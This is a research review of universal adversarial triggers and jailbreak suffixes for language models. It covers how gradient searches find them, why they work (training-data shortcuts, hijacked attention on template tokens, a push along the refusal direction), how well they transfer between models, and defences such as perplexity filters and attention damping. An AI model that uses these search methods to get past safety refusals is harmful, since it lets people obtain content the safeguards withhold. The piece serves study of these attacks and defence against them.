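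One of their tests used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, "A woman is playing a guitar" implies "A woman is making music". When the researchers added one word to the start of the second sentence, accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%.

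They found the words by searching on two models, then tested them on a third. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over the five best words for each correct answer.

| Correct answer | First model | Second model | Third model, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

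The search looks for the trigger a that minimises the average loss toward a chosen wrong label:

```
minimise over a:  average over many inputs x of  L(wrong label, f(a + x))
```

Here f is the model, a + x is the input with the trigger attached, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Averaging L over many inputs makes the trigger universal. Suppose that with one trigger the wrong label has probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 on three inputs, and with another it has a probability of 0.6 on all three. The first trigger has an average loss of 1.54 and the second 0.51, so the search selects the second, which works moderately well on every input.

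Trying every word in the vocabulary on every input would be slow, so Wallace and colleagues estimate how much each replacement would change the loss. They take the dot product of the gradient of the loss and the change in embedding, as GlitchMiner does with the gradient of entropy. If the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2), a token at (1, 1) should lower the loss by 2 and a token at (0, 0) by only 0.5. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the search uses it to rank the candidates and then runs the model on the top-ranked ones.

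### Shortcuts in the training data

The most damaging word for entailment pairs was a common negative pronoun. Wallace and colleagues compared the triggers with a measure of how closely each word is tied to each label in SNLI:

```
PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]
```

If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs with a certain word are, the word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. A word with no connection to the label has a PMI of 0. The negative pronoun had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. Three high-PMI words taken straight from the data, without the search, lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%.

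This also suggests why contradictions were harder to disrupt. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models predict entailment mainly from the words the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

Word statistics explained less of the effect in a second task, in which a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers added a trigger containing a wrong answer, "new york", and the model chose it for 47% of "where" questions. When they changed only the city, to Los Angeles, the rate was 49%. When they cut each question down to "where?", the rate was 100%. The model evidently selected any place name in a suitable context and made little use of the rest of the question.

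These triggers look arbitrary to a person, but each exploits a habit that someone could describe. Wallace and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 used a trigger that exploited no such habit. It was a nonsensical sequence of six tokens that made the model write offensive text whatever the user had written, and it also worked on a version three times as large. In 2023, Zou and others used similar searches on chat models and found suffixes that led the models to answer requests they would normally decline.

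### The last tokens before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how such suffixes work inside a model. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, optimising each for a single request, and then tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

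The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. When they did this to the chat-template tokens just before the reply, nearly every attack failed. Stopping the reply's own tokens from attending directly to the suffix seldom had this effect. In the reverse test, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of which then succeeded.

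Blocking the route to the template tokens stopped most attacks even when the researchers fixed the first words of the reply themselves. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the suffix only produces an agreeable first word, which the model then follows.

To measure how strongly a group of tokens S influences the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score:

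```
dominance(S) = (c_S · Y) / ‖Y‖²
```

Y is the total attention output at that token in one layer, and c_S is the part of it that comes from S. The scores of all tokens sum to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), the total is (4, 2), and its squared length is 20. The suffix then has a score of 14/20 = 0.7, and the request has a score of 2/20 = 0.1.

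Over the upper half of the layers, suffixes found by the search scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten text that urged the model to comply. The request's contribution almost disappeared. Any attention weight on the suffix is unavailable to the request. These suffixes also add a great deal to the output, whereas an attention sink adds little.

Suffixes with higher dominance scores also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where the link was strongest. The relationship held when the researchers measured the score only on prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack. A suffix that drowns out one request should drown out others too, which would explain why some suffixes generalise even though they were not optimised to.

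However, a correlation of 0.55 is only moderate, so there may be other causes. The score measures how much the suffix contributes, not how that contribution affects the reply. Most of the analysis covers one small model and one search method, although the correlation also appeared in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Away from refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), looks at what the suffix changes. It builds on an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's hidden states largely controls refusal. Researchers find this direction by subtracting averages, and Ball and colleagues then measure how far a suffix moves the hidden state back along it:

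```
r    = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests
push = h_without · r − h_with · r
```

Here h_without and h_with are the hidden states at the end of the request, without and with the suffix. If r is (2, 0) and the suffix changes the state from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the push is 6 − 2 = 4. The change in the second coordinate is perpendicular to r, and Ball and colleagues measure it separately.

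They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested each one on the other requests. The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplies the odds of success when the other measured features are average. The last column gives the share of variation that all the features together explain.

| Model | Odds multiplied by | Variation explained |
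|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 19% |

The push was the most important feature in every model except Vicuna, where it mattered more how strongly the request pointed toward refusal before the suffix was added. The change at a right angle to r had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity of meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in every model, so a suffix optimised for a question about fraud is hardly more likely to work on another question about fraud than on an unrelated one.

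This result follows partly from the method. Because r is already known to control refusal, a suffix that reduces refusals should move the state away from r. That movement is a late step in the process, and observing it does not explain why a particular string of tokens causes it. Ben-Tov and colleagues' account could supply the earlier step. If little information about the request reaches the end of the prompt, then little of the information that marks it as harmful will reach that point.

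### Do the same suffixes work on other models?

"Universal" can mean that a trigger works on many inputs to one model or on many models. The evidence for the first is much stronger. Early reports on chat models also suggested the second, because some suffixes found on open models affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether triggers transfer between models, using 13 open models. They repeated the earlier searches three times for each of three sets of source models, and counted how many more harmful answers each target model gave with the trigger than without it. Some triggers affected other models, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The researchers reproduced the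 earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The resistant models had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much more vulnerable. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers written by the resistant chat version. The copy looked almost as safe on ordinary harmful requests, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them compared with 0% for the chat version, but searches found effective triggers for it within a few steps.

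Meade and colleagues' failed searches do not prove that no trigger exists, because the team used one search method and stopped each run after 24 hours. Ball and colleagues used 10,000 suffixes per model and did find some for Llama 2 7B that worked on many requests. They also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse. A suffix that works on several models is possible but hard to find reliably, and preference optimisation makes finding one harder.

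### Does the gibberish mean something to the model?

Some researchers argue that these strings only look meaningless to people. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled versions of 100 ordinary instructions that would produce the same answers. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a replacement p on n answers d_1 to d_n that the model gave to the original:

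```
difference = (1/n) × sum over i of [log P(d_i | p*) − log P(d_i | p)]
```

A typical answer to "Describe the star formation process" was about 80 times less probable under a garbled prompt (score 4.4) than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4 (score 16.3). The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its top rating to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

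Much of this success could come from readable words that survived in the garbled prompts. The one about star formation still contains "stars", and another contains the phrase "data model for a driver". When the search began with GPT-4's paraphrase, the resulting prompt beat that paraphrase on 92% of the instructions, compared with only 54% when the search began with arbitrary tokens. Replacing tokens at random harmed the garbled prompts more than the originals, so the odd tokens do have some effect.

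Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined which tokens matter in 208 machine-generated prompts of ten tokens each. Each prompt led the open model Pythia-6.9B to write a chosen harmless sentence. Nearly three quarters of the prompts could lose at least one token without changing the output. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. Of the earlier tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the output, such as "Tehran", which "Iran" could replace. Others were fillers that could not be removed but that many unrelated tokens could replace. Some of these patterns also appeared in ordinary sentences.

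In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of readable keywords from the effect of anything else in a garbled text. They garbled short passages and asked models normal questions about them. For comparison, they also shuffled the words of each passage and inserted stray symbols. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

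| Passages | Original | Shuffled | Garbled by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic stories | 88% | 27% | 54% |

Keywords alone account for much of the effect, but the searched versions carry additional information that models from different companies can use. The same paper's training experiment is less convincing. Models trained on garbled instructions with normal answers performed about as well as models trained on the original instructions. But on one common-sense test, a Llama model trained with blank instructions scored 60%, compared with 58% for garbled instructions and 53% for the originals, so these models may have learned mostly from the answers.

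In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that machine-made prompts contain more rare tokens than natural ones. They suggest that some of these tokens may be under-trained, like glitch tokens, and therefore have a stronger effect during the search. They did not test this, and a rare token can still be well trained. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few of the model's internal values. But setting those values to zero generally disrupted the machine-made prompts no more than the natural ones, which suggests that the model does not process them with separate mechanisms.

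Each of these garbled prompts replaces a natural text with the same content. An adversarial suffix has no such original, so the findings apply to it only indirectly. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible link, having found that a trigger's embedding lay closest to the text it was optimised to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. The model might then respond as if it had read that text, but the evidence is preliminary and does not show that this closeness causes the effect. A suffix can also work without the model understanding it as a request. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and Xiao found in *FlipJev* that suffixes reversed 46% of the answers of Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text, but at most 4% once the suffixes were reworded. This suggests that Jev was responding to a surface pattern rather than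 an instruction.

### Filtering out strange text

The simplest defence rejects improbable text before the model answers it. A filter can use a language model to compute each message's perplexity and block any message above a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), this filter caught every suffix from the standard search.

A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole message can miss a short suffix in a long one. Suppose a message has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and a suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001. The ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 5, and the whole message has a perplexity of only 10.7. A filter that checks 20 tokens at a time would find a stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

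The filters also blocked about one in ten harmless messages. A product code or a line from a log file can look as improbable as a suffix, so a service that handles such text would need a more lenient threshold.

Attackers can also look for more natural text. When the search in *Baseline Defenses* also had to keep perplexity low, its success rate dropped. At one setting, almost all of the attacks passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the version that checks short stretches of text. Earlier, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers for classifiers that were effective and looked natural to people.

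*LinkPrompt* (2024) tested natural triggers against a different filter, which removes a word if the sentence becomes more predictable without it. In most settings, the filter weakened these triggers less than those from an older method. It also removed useful words, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in some tests.

### Training against triggers

Adversarial training adds triggers to the training examples and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) explores this for classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

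Removing known triggers leaves others. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different random points, they found triggers of similar strength, so a model can have many. Training also changes the model, so a developer has to keep searching for new triggers as training proceeds. These searches take a lot of computing time on chat models. Some of Meade and colleagues' searches on resistant models ran for 24 hours without finding a trigger that worked.

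Their results suggest that preference optimisation can give some protection even when the training data contains no triggers. They don't show which part of that training is responsible, and the resistant models also differed from the others in their data and developers.

### Weakening the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their explanation into a defence that needs no training. While the model processes a prompt, the defence reduces the contributions of some connections from the user's text to the template tokens, cutting the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their original size. It does this for every prompt, so it doesn't have to detect a suffix.

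In the earlier example, reducing the suffix's contribution from (3, 1) to (0.3, 0.1) lowers its dominance from 0.7 to 0.17 and raises the request's from 0.1 to 0.38. The table shows the effect on 1,500 attack prompts and on two tests of normal performance, MMLU and AlpacaEval (which rates answers to everyday instructions).

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
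|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

Attack success fell by more than half in every model, with a small downside. This is also the best evidence that the suffix causes the failure by influencing the template tokens, since weakening a few strong connections prevented most attacks.

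The test used only suffixes found by searching on the unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search against the protected model and might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker connections. Defences often do much worse against attacks adapted to them. Liu, Wang and Xiao cite a study that bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, although the reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.
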